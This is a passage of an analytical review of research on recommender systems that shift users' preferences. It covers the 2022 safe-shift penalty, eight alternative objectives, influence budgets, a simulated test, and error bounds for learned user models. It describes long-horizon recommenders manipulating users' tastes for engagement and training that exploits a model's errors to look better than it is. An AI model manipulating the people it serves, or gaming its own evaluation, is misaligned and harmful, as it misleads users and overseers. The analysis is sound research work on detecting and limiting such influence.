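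If tastes can also grow stronger, enough engagement can outweigh the penalty. In the cooking example, adding the score under the viewer's original tastes made cooking the better choice over five steps, 6.0 to 5.8. But once the viewer's taste for politics reaches 1, each further political video scores 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, while a cooking video scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. By the seventh step, politics is ahead, 8.6 to 8.4. To favor cooking over any number of steps, the designer would have to give the original tastes at least twice the weight of the current ones. The right weight depends on how much stronger the viewer's tastes can become, which the designer would have to learn from the forecast.

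### Whose preferences should count

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. They used the dynamic-reward process described earlier, in which a person's internal state determines their preferences, meaning how they evaluate each action.

| Objective | How it scores what the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
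| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | Rewards any change that makes them approve afterward |
| Initial reward | By the preferences they start with | Can hold people in their starting state, or even push them out of it |
| Natural-shift reward | By the preferences they would have had at that step without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and can still push people off it |
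| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, counting only the next step | Allows influence that pays off at once, and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
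| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could reach, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The engagement objective corresponds to the first row, and the two safe-shift terms correspond to initial reward and natural-shift reward. The penalized objective is therefore a weighted sum of three of these eight objectives, and the weaknesses of all three are relevant to it.

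Initial reward can cause lock-in. In the conspiracy example, it protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the best policy under initial reward keeps him a believer, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back. Updating the system with his latest preferences may not help, because by then he sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories.

A platform that uses the penalty should choose carefully when to measure users' "initial" preferences. If it measures them on the day the new recommender launches, it treats any shifts the previous recommender caused as safe. Measuring from each user's first interaction avoids this, but then the baseline may be ten years old.

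Scoring by initial preferences doesn't necessarily preserve them, either. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and value each step of it at −10. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

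The natural-shift baseline doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would never become a poet and discover that he hates it, so his natural preferences would stay as they are now. Optimizing natural-shift reward would also push him into poetry. The penalized objective then counts the preferences of the Derek who dreams of being a poet twice, and those of the Derek who is living as one once. If a life without poetry counts as 0, an equal-weight sum favors pushing him whenever the ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at more than 5.

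### Does hedging help?

The 2024 paper tests each objective separately, but three more of its examples allow a check on the sum.

- In the clickbait example, a trusting user gives honest news 5 units of engagement and clickbait 6, while a disillusioned user gives either only 2. Inaction here means showing honest news, so a user on the natural course never loses trust. The natural-shift term gives clickbait 6 units every time, however disillusioned the actual user has become.
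- Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. By his original standard he is now doing well. By his new one he is anxious and still falling short.
- In an abstract case, influencing a person makes them rate everything 20 points higher. Both before and after the change, they would rather have been left alone, by a margin of 5 points.

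The table below gives the scores per step once the person has settled into each policy.

| Policy | Current | Initial | Natural | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest news | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Always clickbait | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Leave Charlie alone | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Persuade Charlie to aim for three | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Leave the person alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Influence the person to rate everything higher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

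The sum corrects the safe-shift terms in the first two cases. In the clickbait case, the recommender would choose clickbait and make Charlie anxious under each baseline alone, but in the sum, the user's current dissatisfaction is just enough to prevent this.

It fails in the third case. The person never wants the influence, but their scores after it are high enough to outweigh both safe-shift terms. The failure comes from adding scores from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale, an assumption that economists and philosophers dispute. D makes this assumption too, because it subtracts one version's score from another's. Fixing the length of every preference vector at 1, as in the simulated experiments, limits how far the scores can rise.

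### Stricter limits on influence

Constrained real-time reward lets the system maximize current satisfaction, but only with policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Under this constraint the system leaves Derek alone, and inaction is the best policy in all five of the paper's examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies. The constraint would be severe for a recommender whose baseline is random slates. Almost any personalized feed shows people more of some things than a random one does, so if tastes respond to exposure at all, the feed will change them differently than random slates would.

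ParetoUD takes a different approach. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every internal state θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Several policies may pass this test. Pareto efficiency then removes any policy for which another passing policy is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one.

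ParetoUD can allow an assistant to influence a person's preferences. Suppose Taylor is undecided between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade him of either. As a cook he would prefer cooking, and as a teacher he would prefer teaching, but in both cases he would consider staying undecided the worst outcome, as he does now. ParetoUD therefore permits the assistant to persuade him either way.

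In Derek's case, the unhappy poet objects, so the assistant must do nothing. The same happens with Bob. *Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD, arguing that inaction always qualifies and that the rule would often recommend it in practice. The first claim is slightly wrong, because inaction always passes the desirability test but can fail the efficiency test, as in Taylor's example. The second is probably right for recommenders. If a user could come to love any topic, extra time for cooking means less for something else, and the version of the user who would have loved that other topic is worse off than with the default mix.

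ParetoUD isn't always cautious, though. It allows the assistant to make Charlie aim for three units of water. Whatever target Charlie might have, he is closer to it when he drinks two units than when he drinks one, so every version of him favors the change. The added anxiety doesn't count, because each version compares the two policies by its own fixed standard, and none scores the move from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their framework. They suggest that future work let the reward functions reflect that people may care about how they come to change as well as about what they get.

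### The case for beneficial influence

These safeguards all treat a system's influence as something to minimize or justify, but some systems exist to change people. Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation gives the example of a system that chooses the order of math exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them more interested in mathematics.

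Penalizing shifts away from a safe baseline would count against a system that leads a student to enjoy math. If the student would have disliked math on the natural course, their new preferences are far from both baselines, and the exercises they now like score low under either one.

It is hard to permit such cases without also permitting the bad ones. The 2024 paper describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same states, actions and rewards as the one in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can't distinguish the two cases. D is such a formula, so it gives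 them the same score. People judge the cases differently because of what they think of exercise and conspiracy theories. Even then, Diana might have good reasons to stay on the couch, and the nudge could be paternalistic.

Some researchers prefer to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. This spares designers from deciding which political or personal changes are good for people. That is sensible, because companies have a financial interest in concluding that profitable influence is beneficial, and a person's approval after the change is weak evidence when the system may have produced that approval too. But nearly any system that deals with people influences them, so a ban on intentional influence would rule out tutoring systems while still allowing influence that occurs as a side effect.

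The penalty proposed in 2022 is a milder form of caution, because it discourages unfamiliar shifts without forbidding them. Carroll and colleagues present a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate. A designer could also add a shift that a user has asked for, such as learning to enjoy jazz, to the list of safe shifts, and score items by the tastes the user hopes to acquire. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly propose asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and having the recommender take the answer into account. They add that a platform's interests may conflict directly with what users say they want.

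For tutoring and similar services, a requested course seems a much better baseline than either existing one. It works less well for an ordinary feed, because few people have a plan for how their tastes should change.

### Influence budgets

A designer could also accept some influence and limit the total. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the person's average preference state under a policy π with the average under a baseline policy π₀:

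Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is any suitable distance. The policy is acceptable only if the gaps Δₜ add up to no more than a budget B over the whole period, and no single gap exceeds a cap δ_max.

This measures the change itself, unlike D. Suppose the viewer in the cooking example watches three political videos and then two cooking videos, with the original tastes as the baseline. The viewer's taste for politics exceeds its original level by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 at the five steps, so the shift uses up 1.8 of the budget. D is only 0.6, because it stops growing when the recommender goes back to cooking. The shift continues to use up the budget after that because the viewer's taste for politics is still above its original level.

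The recommender also cannot exceed either limit, however much engagement it would gain by doing so. In the cooking example, by contrast, a long enough horizon made it worthwhile to incur the penalty.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap in their proposal to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any moment. With a cap of 0.6, a recommender could shift someone by 0.6 in a single step, while a gradual change would have to stop at the same point. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a small shift that stays within the budget over a month may exceed it over a year.

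Averaging before measuring the distance can hide polarization. If a recommender pushes half of its users to the left and half to the right, their average may not move, so the gap would be zero. D avoids this problem because it compares values for each user before averaging. A platform could correct this flaw in the budget by calculating the gap separately for each person, but it would then need a reliable forecast for each one. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments and leave the distance, both limits and the baseline for others to choose.

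### The baseline problem in work on side effects

AI safety researchers faced a similar choice of baseline when studying side effects, before anyone applied the idea to preferences. A side effect is a change that a system causes because its reward leaves that change out. For example, a cleaning robot may break a vase if it is rewarded only for a clean floor. One remedy is to penalize changes to the surroundings, measured against a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from eating the food in the kitchen. Comparing with what would have happened without the robot avoids penalizing it for changes other people make.

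Carroll and colleagues say their safe shifts play the same role as the baseline in that work. Initial preferences correspond to the starting state, and natural shifts correspond to what would have happened anyway.

Inaction can be a poor baseline when people are already on a bad course. *Constructive Alignment* gives addiction, discrimination and violence as examples, and argues that protecting someone's agency may require intervention. If someone's gambling would get worse without help, both the natural-shift penalty and a budget based on inaction would count recovery as a departure from the safe baseline. The paper also suggests that the baseline should depend on the setting, so that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

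## The simulated test of the penalty

Carroll and colleagues tested their forecasts and penalty on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up at every step. All results below come from this one simulator.

### Tastes on a circle

The simulator represents each item and each user's preferences as a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so a single angle on a circle describes each one. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The simulator divides the circle into 36 bins of 10°, and the platform has the same amount of content in each.

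The directions have no inherent meaning, but the slides from Carroll and colleagues' conference talk illustrate them with a range of tastes from sensationalized news to dry journalism.

The users' initial tastes follow a bell curve centered on 130° with a standard deviation of 20°, so about two thirds of users start between 110° and 150°. They choose items by the logit rule, but their decisiveness β depends on where their tastes lie. It has a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°.

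These peaks make some users more rewarding than others. Under the choice rule, a user at 80° who picks from a balanced slate gets an average value of about 0.45 per item, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86 because they more reliably pick what they like. A recommender in the simulator can therefore get more reward by making its users more predictable, which is what Russell worried about.

### How the simulated users change

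The rule for preference change comes from an economics paper, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), which models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone who moves to a town with no opera but many hiking trails might come to think of themselves as the outdoor type, because life there is better for a person who likes hiking. In the theory, people weigh how satisfied they would be under the new worldview against how they would judge the same life under their present one.

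In the simulator, a user with tastes u gives each possible set of next tastes u′ the value

V(u′) = E[λ x · u + (1 − λ) x · u′]

Here x is the item the user expects to choose next if they adopt u′. The first term is that item's value under the user's present tastes, and the second is its value under the new ones. Users then pick their next tastes by another logit rule, which makes tastes with a higher V more likely. The item x must depend on u′, although the printed formula doesn't show this. Otherwise the first term would be the same for every u′, and present tastes would have no effect on the choice.

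Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9. They call it a "mindset flexibility" parameter, which is confusing because a higher λ makes people less flexible. In the online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues, the highest λ describes a maximally inflexible person. At 0.9, the simulated users are fairly stubborn, giving their present tastes nine times as much weight as their new ones.

Even so, a recommender can tip them from one peak to the other. Suppose a user expects a balanced feed and compares only the two peaks:

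| User's present tastes | Value of moving to 80° | Value of moving to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| 130° | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| 180° | −0.03 | 0.09 |

Carroll and colleagues call the peaks at 80° and 270° attractor points. At the usual starting point of 130°, the user finds 80° far more attractive than 270°. If a recommender first moves the user to 180°, 270° becomes the more attractive peak, and the user's own tendency to drift then helps the recommender.

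In the original theory, people can plan their whole future, while the simulated users look only one step ahead. They most resemble the person that Bernheim and colleagues call naive, who assumes that each new worldview will last. Such a person never cycles among worldviews, because each switch brings more satisfaction, judged by the new worldview, than the old life did, judged by the old one. The switching therefore eventually stops. The simulator's randomness removes that guarantee, but users still tend to move toward tastes that are easy to satisfy.

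What users find convenient also depends on what they expect the feed to offer. At first they expect the platform's overall mix. After each slate, they expect later slates to have an exaggerated version of its mix. The simulator models this by cubing each item's share and rescaling. If 60 percent of a slate is sensational news and 40 percent is dry, the user expects about 77 percent and 23 percent in future. Carroll and colleagues justify this by availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. A lopsided slate therefore shifts tastes by changing what users expect to be offered.

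The random recommender always shows the same balanced slate, so it leaves these expectations even. Users' tastes stay fairly spread out under it but drift mostly toward 80°. This natural preference shift is one of the two safe baselines.

### The logs and the slates

The simulated logs contain 10,000 histories of 10 steps each. Carroll and colleagues trained the user model on 7,500 of them and kept 2,500 to check its predictions. Two recommenders produced the logs, half each:

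- One picked at random among 72 slates, each concentrated on one part of the circle. These slates had 36 possible centers and two possible widths.
- The other showed the balanced slate 80 percent of the time and one of the 72 concentrated slates the rest of the time.

The user model was a small two-layer transformer. It received the true choice model, including how β varies around the circle, so it didn't have to discover that people near 270° choose more consistently. But it had to learn from the logs how tastes move.

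The tested recommenders could choose from only six slates, to make training easier. Each slate was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60°, and the centers were spread around the circle. None of the six was balanced, so no recommender could copy the random one. Alternating between opposite slates wouldn't have had the same effect either, because users exaggerate whichever slate they saw last.

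Carroll and colleagues trained these recommenders with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes. The discount factor γ was 0.99 for the long-horizon recommenders and 0 for the myopic ones. Each recommender was a small network with a memory of earlier steps, and a training run took less than half an hour on a laptop. To speed up learning, they included running estimates of the user's initial, current and natural preferences in the network's inputs, along with the latest slate and choice.

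### How close the forecasts came

The benchmark for the forecasts is an oracle that uses the simulator's true rules for preference change to calculate exactly what the record of slates and choices implies. Its forecasts are sometimes wrong because choices are partly random, but no method can do better on average with the same record.

The learned model came close to this benchmark when it predicted users' next preferences in the 2,500 histories kept for checking. Its estimates of initial preferences were also nearly as good as the oracle's, with slightly higher prediction loss and very slightly higher accuracy, which Carroll and colleagues attributed to chance.

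When the model was given a moderately wrong map of β, its estimates of next preferences stayed close to the oracle's, and its estimates of initial preferences worsened even less.

The researchers also tested the model's estimates of counterfactual preferences, which the natural-shift penalty depends on. For each user in the checking set, they ran the simulator again with the random recommender and compared the user's resulting preferences with the model's estimate. The model did somewhat worse than in the other tests. The researchers suggest two reasons: the calculation starts from an approximate estimate of the user's initial preferences, and it then has to predict the effects of a different recommender.

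Another test, of the whole population, had the model simulate 1,000 users with the random recommender, starting from empty histories. Their spread of tastes looked much like that of 1,000 users in the simulated environment itself. Carroll and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can forecast the effects of a recommender that was not in its training data.

The test was easier than that suggests. In half of the logs, every slate had an 80 percent chance of being the balanced one, so about a tenth of those histories, or roughly 400, should consist of ten balanced slates in a row. These are the same kind of history that the random recommender produces. The model still had to learn from a mixture of histories, but it didn't have to extrapolate far.

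### Four recommenders under the true dynamics

Carroll and colleagues first tested the penalty with the oracle, to separate its effects from errors in the learned model. They trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and calculated every score from the true rules. The penalized recommenders maximized the sum of engagement and the two safe-shift terms, all weighted equally.

The table below gives totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs. An item can be worth at most 1, so no total could exceed 10 if these runs lasted 10 steps, like those in the logs. The last two columns give D, the value of the chosen items by current tastes minus their value by safe tastes.

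| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum | D from initial | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

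Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one. It did this by moving users' tastes away from where they began and concentrating them in one region. The items users chose had a slightly negative total value when judged by their initial tastes, and an even lower value when judged by the tastes they would have developed under the random recommender. These values are negative because an item at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone with tastes at 130° and −0.98 to someone with tastes at 80°.

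The myopic recommender pushed users the same way but less strongly. Its D was about 3.7 against either baseline, roughly half that of the long-horizon recommender. This fits the earlier simulations in which recommenders changed people without any incentive to do so.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe courses. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of 30 percent, which left it about 8 percent below the unpenalized myopic recommender. The penalty is meant to cause some of that loss, because the missing engagement came from changing people. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it would be very large for a commercial platform.

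The penalized long-horizon recommender has a D of −0.93. The value is negative because users' tastes shifted, but they chose items that suited their original tastes better than their current ones. For example, an item at 130° is worth 1 to a user whose tastes are still at 130° but only 0.64 to one whose tastes have drifted to 80°. The original form of the objective gives each D a weight of 1/3, so the negative value becomes a bonus of 0.31 for the recommender.

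The penalized myopic recommender did better than the unpenalized myopic one on all three measures, even engagement, which the unpenalized one was designed to maximize. A myopic recommender doesn't account for the later effects of its choices, so changing its objective can increase engagement by luck. Carroll and colleagues call the behavior of such systems "somewhat arbitrary". A platform shouldn't expect the penalty to raise engagement in general.

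The differences between the rows are large compared with the standard errors, which are all below 0.1. But those errors measure only the variation among the 1,000 runs of each trained recommender, not how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same kind of recommender again.

The random recommender's score would also be a useful comparison. A user who has settled at 80° gets about 4.5 from ten balanced slates, so the penalized recommender's 5.28 may not be far above what a feed with no personalization would score.

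### Does the ranking depend on the weights?

Carroll and colleagues report that, by the sum of the three scores, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender is 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which is 40 percent worse than their penalized recommender. These percentages are ratios of the sums in the table. They are hard to interpret because the scores can be negative and adding the same amount to every score would change the ratios.

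The ranking of the recommenders is more robust. Suppose engagement has a weight of 1 and each safe-shift score has a weight of w. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender does worse than the penalized long-horizon recommender when w is above about 0.18, and worse than the unpenalized myopic one when w is above about 0.34. Someone who gave each safe-shift score half the weight of engagement would therefore still rank the unpenalized long-horizon recommender last.

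### Replacing the true dynamics with the learned model

A real platform has no oracle, so it would have to use the learned model both to train its recommender and to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues tested each substitution on long-horizon recommenders. In the next table, "trained on true users" means training on the simulator's users, and "trained on the model" means training on the learned model of those users.

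| Recommender | Scores | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | True | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| | Estimated | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | True | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| | Estimated | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the model | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
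| | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the model | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained on the learned model achieved a true sum of 15.52, only about 3 percent below that of the recommender trained on the true users. Training this way exposes no true user to a half-trained recommender, which is the method's practical appeal.

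The model was much less reliable for evaluating recommenders. For the unpenalized recommender trained on true users, the estimated score by natural tastes is 2.05, but the true score is −1.09. The estimate of D from the natural course is 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. Someone with only the estimates would conclude that this recommender showed people things they would have moderately enjoyed anyway, when they would have disliked them overall.

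The errors are largest for the recommenders that change people's preferences most. The estimated sums are off by 1.18 and 0.37 for the two penalized recommenders, and by 2.58 and 3.81 for the two unpenalized ones. Most of the 3.81 error comes from the natural-taste score, which depends on the counterfactual estimate. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the model, the engagement estimate is nearly exact, but the natural-taste estimate is too high by 3.31.

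The training data probably explain this, because they include plenty of harmless feeds but very few of the kind it was most important for the model to recognize. A recommender that steers people toward one region probably shows similar slates many times in a row, and the logs contain almost nothing like that. When slates are drawn at random from the 72 concentrated ones, fewer than one history in ten million would have all ten slates centered within 30° of a given direction.

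Whether the recommenders trained on true users or on the model, the penalized one has a much higher estimated sum than the unpenalized one. This is the comparison that matters most to Carroll and colleagues, who emphasize that the estimates keep the recommenders in the right order. But the estimates don't preserve the order of all four. The penalized recommender trained on true users has a higher true sum than the penalized one trained on the model (16.05 to 15.52), but a lower estimated sum (14.87 to 15.15).

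The reversal is small, but in both pairs the estimates are skewed toward the recommender trained on the model, by about 0.8 points relative to the true values in the penalized pair and 1.2 in the unpenalized pair. One would expect this when the same model is used to train a recommender and then to evaluate it, because training can exploit the model's errors as well as its accurate predictions.

The comparison also leaves out the myopic recommenders, and including them would have made the test harder. The true sums of the two unpenalized recommenders in the first table differ by 3.36, which is less than the largest error in the estimates, 3.81. Penalized and unpenalized recommenders were easier to tell apart because their true sums differ by about 10 or 12.

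### A score that is also the target

The researchers trained the penalized recommenders on the same sum they then used to judge them. The penalized long-horizon recommender gets the highest sum, which shows that the training worked and that a much better score was achievable with these six slates. This result can't show that the sum measures what is good for users, because any objective would look successful if it were also used as the test.

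The scores of the unpenalized recommenders avoid this problem, since they weren't trained on the safe-shift terms. The recommender whose effects looked most worrying when Carroll and colleagues plotted users' tastes over time scored lowest on those terms. But the plots show only that tastes moved and bunched together. The researchers themselves judged this potentially undesirable, asking what it would mean if the circle stood for political views.

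Nothing in the simulator makes a preference of 270° bad for users. Users there choose more consistently and get more value from each item by their own current standards. The researchers say that engagement isn't the same as actual value, so a move to the more engaging attractor is not necessarily an improvement. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption of the experiment, not a finding. A more independent check would have been to train a recommender with only one of the two baselines and judge it by the other, or by a third not used in training.

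### A setting where manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people. They put a highly rewarding attractor within reach and started nearly everyone on the same side of it. The users never leave and pick something from every slate. The experiment can therefore show what the penalty does when a recommender gains from manipulation, but the 31 percent gain from planning ahead doesn't indicate how much a recommender would gain from manipulation on a real platform.

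The setup also made the penalty's task easier. The initial tastes lie around 130° and the natural ones drift toward 80°. These are only 50° apart, so an item halfway between them is worth 0.91 to both. The profitable attractor lies on the far side of the circle from both baselines, so both penalties discourage shifts toward it.

If the natural drift had led toward 270° instead, the natural-taste term would have given items there a score close to 1, and only the initial-taste term would have opposed the shift. For a user already at 270°, an item there would have scored 1 + 1 − 0.77 = 1.23 in the equal-weight sum, while an item that matched their original tastes would have scored 1 − 0.77 − 0.77 = −0.54. The penalized objective would therefore have favored keeping that user at the attractor.

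## How far a learned preference model can be trusted

The penalty can protect people only from shifts that the user model predicts. In the simulated test, the model made its largest errors on the recommenders that shifted preferences most. A real platform would have no record of users' true preferences, so it couldn't detect such errors by comparing the model's predictions with them.

### What the logs contain

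Carroll and colleagues made the random baseline easy to learn by filling half of their training histories mostly with the balanced slate, to represent a platform that had already used something close to its safe baseline. The logs also contained each of the six slates that the trained recommenders could later choose, so the model had to predict responses to new sequences of slates but never to a new slate.

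Real platforms choose slates to suit each user, so their logs may contain little random exposure. Suppose a platform has a million users who see ten slates each, and it is willing to make 1 percent of all slates random. If it gives 1 percent of users an entirely random feed, it gets 10,000 complete histories of the kind the baseline requires. Scattering the same number of random slates across all users would almost certainly produce none, because the chance that a given user sees ten in a row is one in a hundred billion billion. The model would then have to extrapolate from isolated random slates to an entirely random feed.

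Even with plentiful logs, a learned preference model can be wrong about what causes preferences to shift. A platform might show more football during a World Cup, when people become keener on football anyway. Unless the logs record the tournament, the model will attribute the whole change to the slates.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason for optimism about learning from past data. The researchers ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that accuracy on past data predicted users' later ratings of the recommendations well, although beyond a certain point more accuracy brought little improvement. But they drew the past data uniformly at random to remove the bias a working recommender introduces. They also measured ratings, which can stay high while preferences shift.

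### How errors add up

The model uses its own predictions as history, so one mistake can affect every later step. The total error has a simple upper bound.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that, on the histories the new recommender produces, the model's distribution for the next step (the user's choice together with any preferences that enter the score) is always within ε of the true one in total variation distance. Suppose also that the score at each step lies between −1 and 1, as the value of an item does in the 2022 simulator.

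Now imagine a real user and a simulated one side by side, both using the new recommender. As long as their histories match, we can pair their random outcomes so that they differ with a probability of at most ε at each step. The probability that they have diverged by step t is then at most tε. After that their scores can differ by at most 2, so their expected scores at step t differ by at most 2tε. Over H steps, the total error is at most

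2ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)

With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the error in one score could reach 1.1. The penalized objective adds three such scores, so its error could reach 3.3, and a designer could be sure of ranking two recommenders correctly only if their true sums differed by more than 6.6. In the simulated test, the penalized and unpenalized long-horizon recommenders differed by almost 10, which is enough. The two unpenalized recommenders differed by only 3.4, so a designer couldn't be sure of ranking them correctly.

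The bound soon becomes too large to be useful for longer forecasts. After 200 steps, which a heavy user might reach in a day, the bound for a single score is 402, while the highest and lowest possible totals are only 400 apart.

This is the worst case, in which an early mistake spoils every later score. If the effects of a mistake disappear after k steps, the total error is at most about 2εkH. For 100 steps and k = 5, that gives 10 instead of 101. Whether mistakes fade depends on how people's tastes change. Someone who tends to return to their old tastes is easier to forecast than someone whose tastes could shift in either direction after a small push.

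### Why a good test score is not enough

Designers usually test a model on logs they kept out of training. This measures the model's average error on histories that the old recommenders produced, but the bound depends on its error on the new recommender's histories.

Suppose the model predicts perfectly except after a long run of similar slates, where it is completely wrong. If one logged history in a thousand contains such a run, the average error on the old logs is 0.001. A new recommender that always shows similar slates produces those histories a thousand times as often, so the average error rises to 1. A neural network may generalize well to the unfamiliar histories, but testing it on the old logs cannot confirm this.

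Even for the old recommenders, the test score isn't enough to determine ε. The score is the same logarithmic penalty used in training, and it never reaches zero because people choose partly at random. Bounding the error requires knowing how far the model's average penalty is above the lowest achievable average, and nobody knows that lowest value for real users. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an average error of at most ε if the excess is at most 2ε². For ε = 0.01 this is 0.0002, whereas random guessing among 36 kinds of item has a penalty of about 3.6.

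All of this concerns predicted choices, while D depends on preferences. Since different preferences can produce the same choices, a model could predict every choice probability exactly and still be wrong about what people want. Choice data can help bound the error in a forecast of clicks or watch time, but bounding the error in a forecast of preferences also requires assumptions about how preferences produce choices.

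### When training exploits the model

Training a recommender on the learned model favors policies with high predicted scores, and some policies score highly only because the model is wrong. Suppose 100 policies all have a true score of 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 policies, and the recommender can learn to steer simulated users into situations where the model overestimates its score.

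Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies only on existing logs, has the same problem. A common remedy is to train several models on the same logs and lower a policy's score where their predictions disagree. Suppose politics has an estimated score of 7 and the models typically differ by 2, while cooking has a score of 6 and they differ by 0.1. Subtracting the disagreement leaves politics at 5 and cooking at 5.9. This might have helped in the 2022 test, where the largest errors made manipulative recommenders look better than they were. But it detects only errors that the models don't share. If they all use the same wrong choice model, they may agree on the same wrong preferences.

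Other methods keep the new policy close to the behavior recorded in the logs. This is a sensible precaution in ordinary control problems, but here it can preserve the influence the designer wants to remove. If the old feed radicalized people, the logs contain plenty of data on radicalizing feeds but little on random ones, so a method that stays close to the logs would favor the old feed.

A designer can also start from real histories and simulate only a few steps at a time. With ε = 0.01, the bound for three steps is 0.12. However, three steps may be too few to show the slow changes in taste that the method was built to find.

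### Different theories of how people change

The learned model doesn't need a hand-written rule for preference change, but its only test used users who followed one such rule. Other rules in this literature predict quite different harms:

| Assumed rule | Main effect it predicts |
|---|---|
| People adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy | Tastes gather where people are easiest to please |
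| People come to like what they see | A recommender can lead people almost anywhere |
| People move toward content they like and away from content they dislike | A population splits into opposite camps |
| Each liked recommendation strengthens the taste for similar ones | Interests become narrower and more intense |
| People get used to content and return to a baseline | Shifts fade, and so does enjoyment |
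| People click less when they notice their opinions moving | The platform loses engagement |
| Tastes follow AI-generated content, which in turn follows what people pick | Variety disappears |

Mihaela Curmei and colleagues, in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write the mere-exposure effect as

u′ = u + γ(x − u)

where x is the recommended item and γ sets how far preferences u move toward it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use biased assimilation instead. People move toward x if they like it and away from it if they don't:

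u′ ∝ u + η(x · u)x

Here η sets the strength of the effect, and the result is rescaled to length 1.

For example, suppose two people's tastes lie 60° and 120° from the same item, and both people see that item 30 times, with γ and η equal to 0.1. Under mere exposure, the gap between their preference vectors shrinks to 4 percent of its original size. Under biased assimilation, the vectors end up about 6° and 174° from the item, which makes them nearly opposite.

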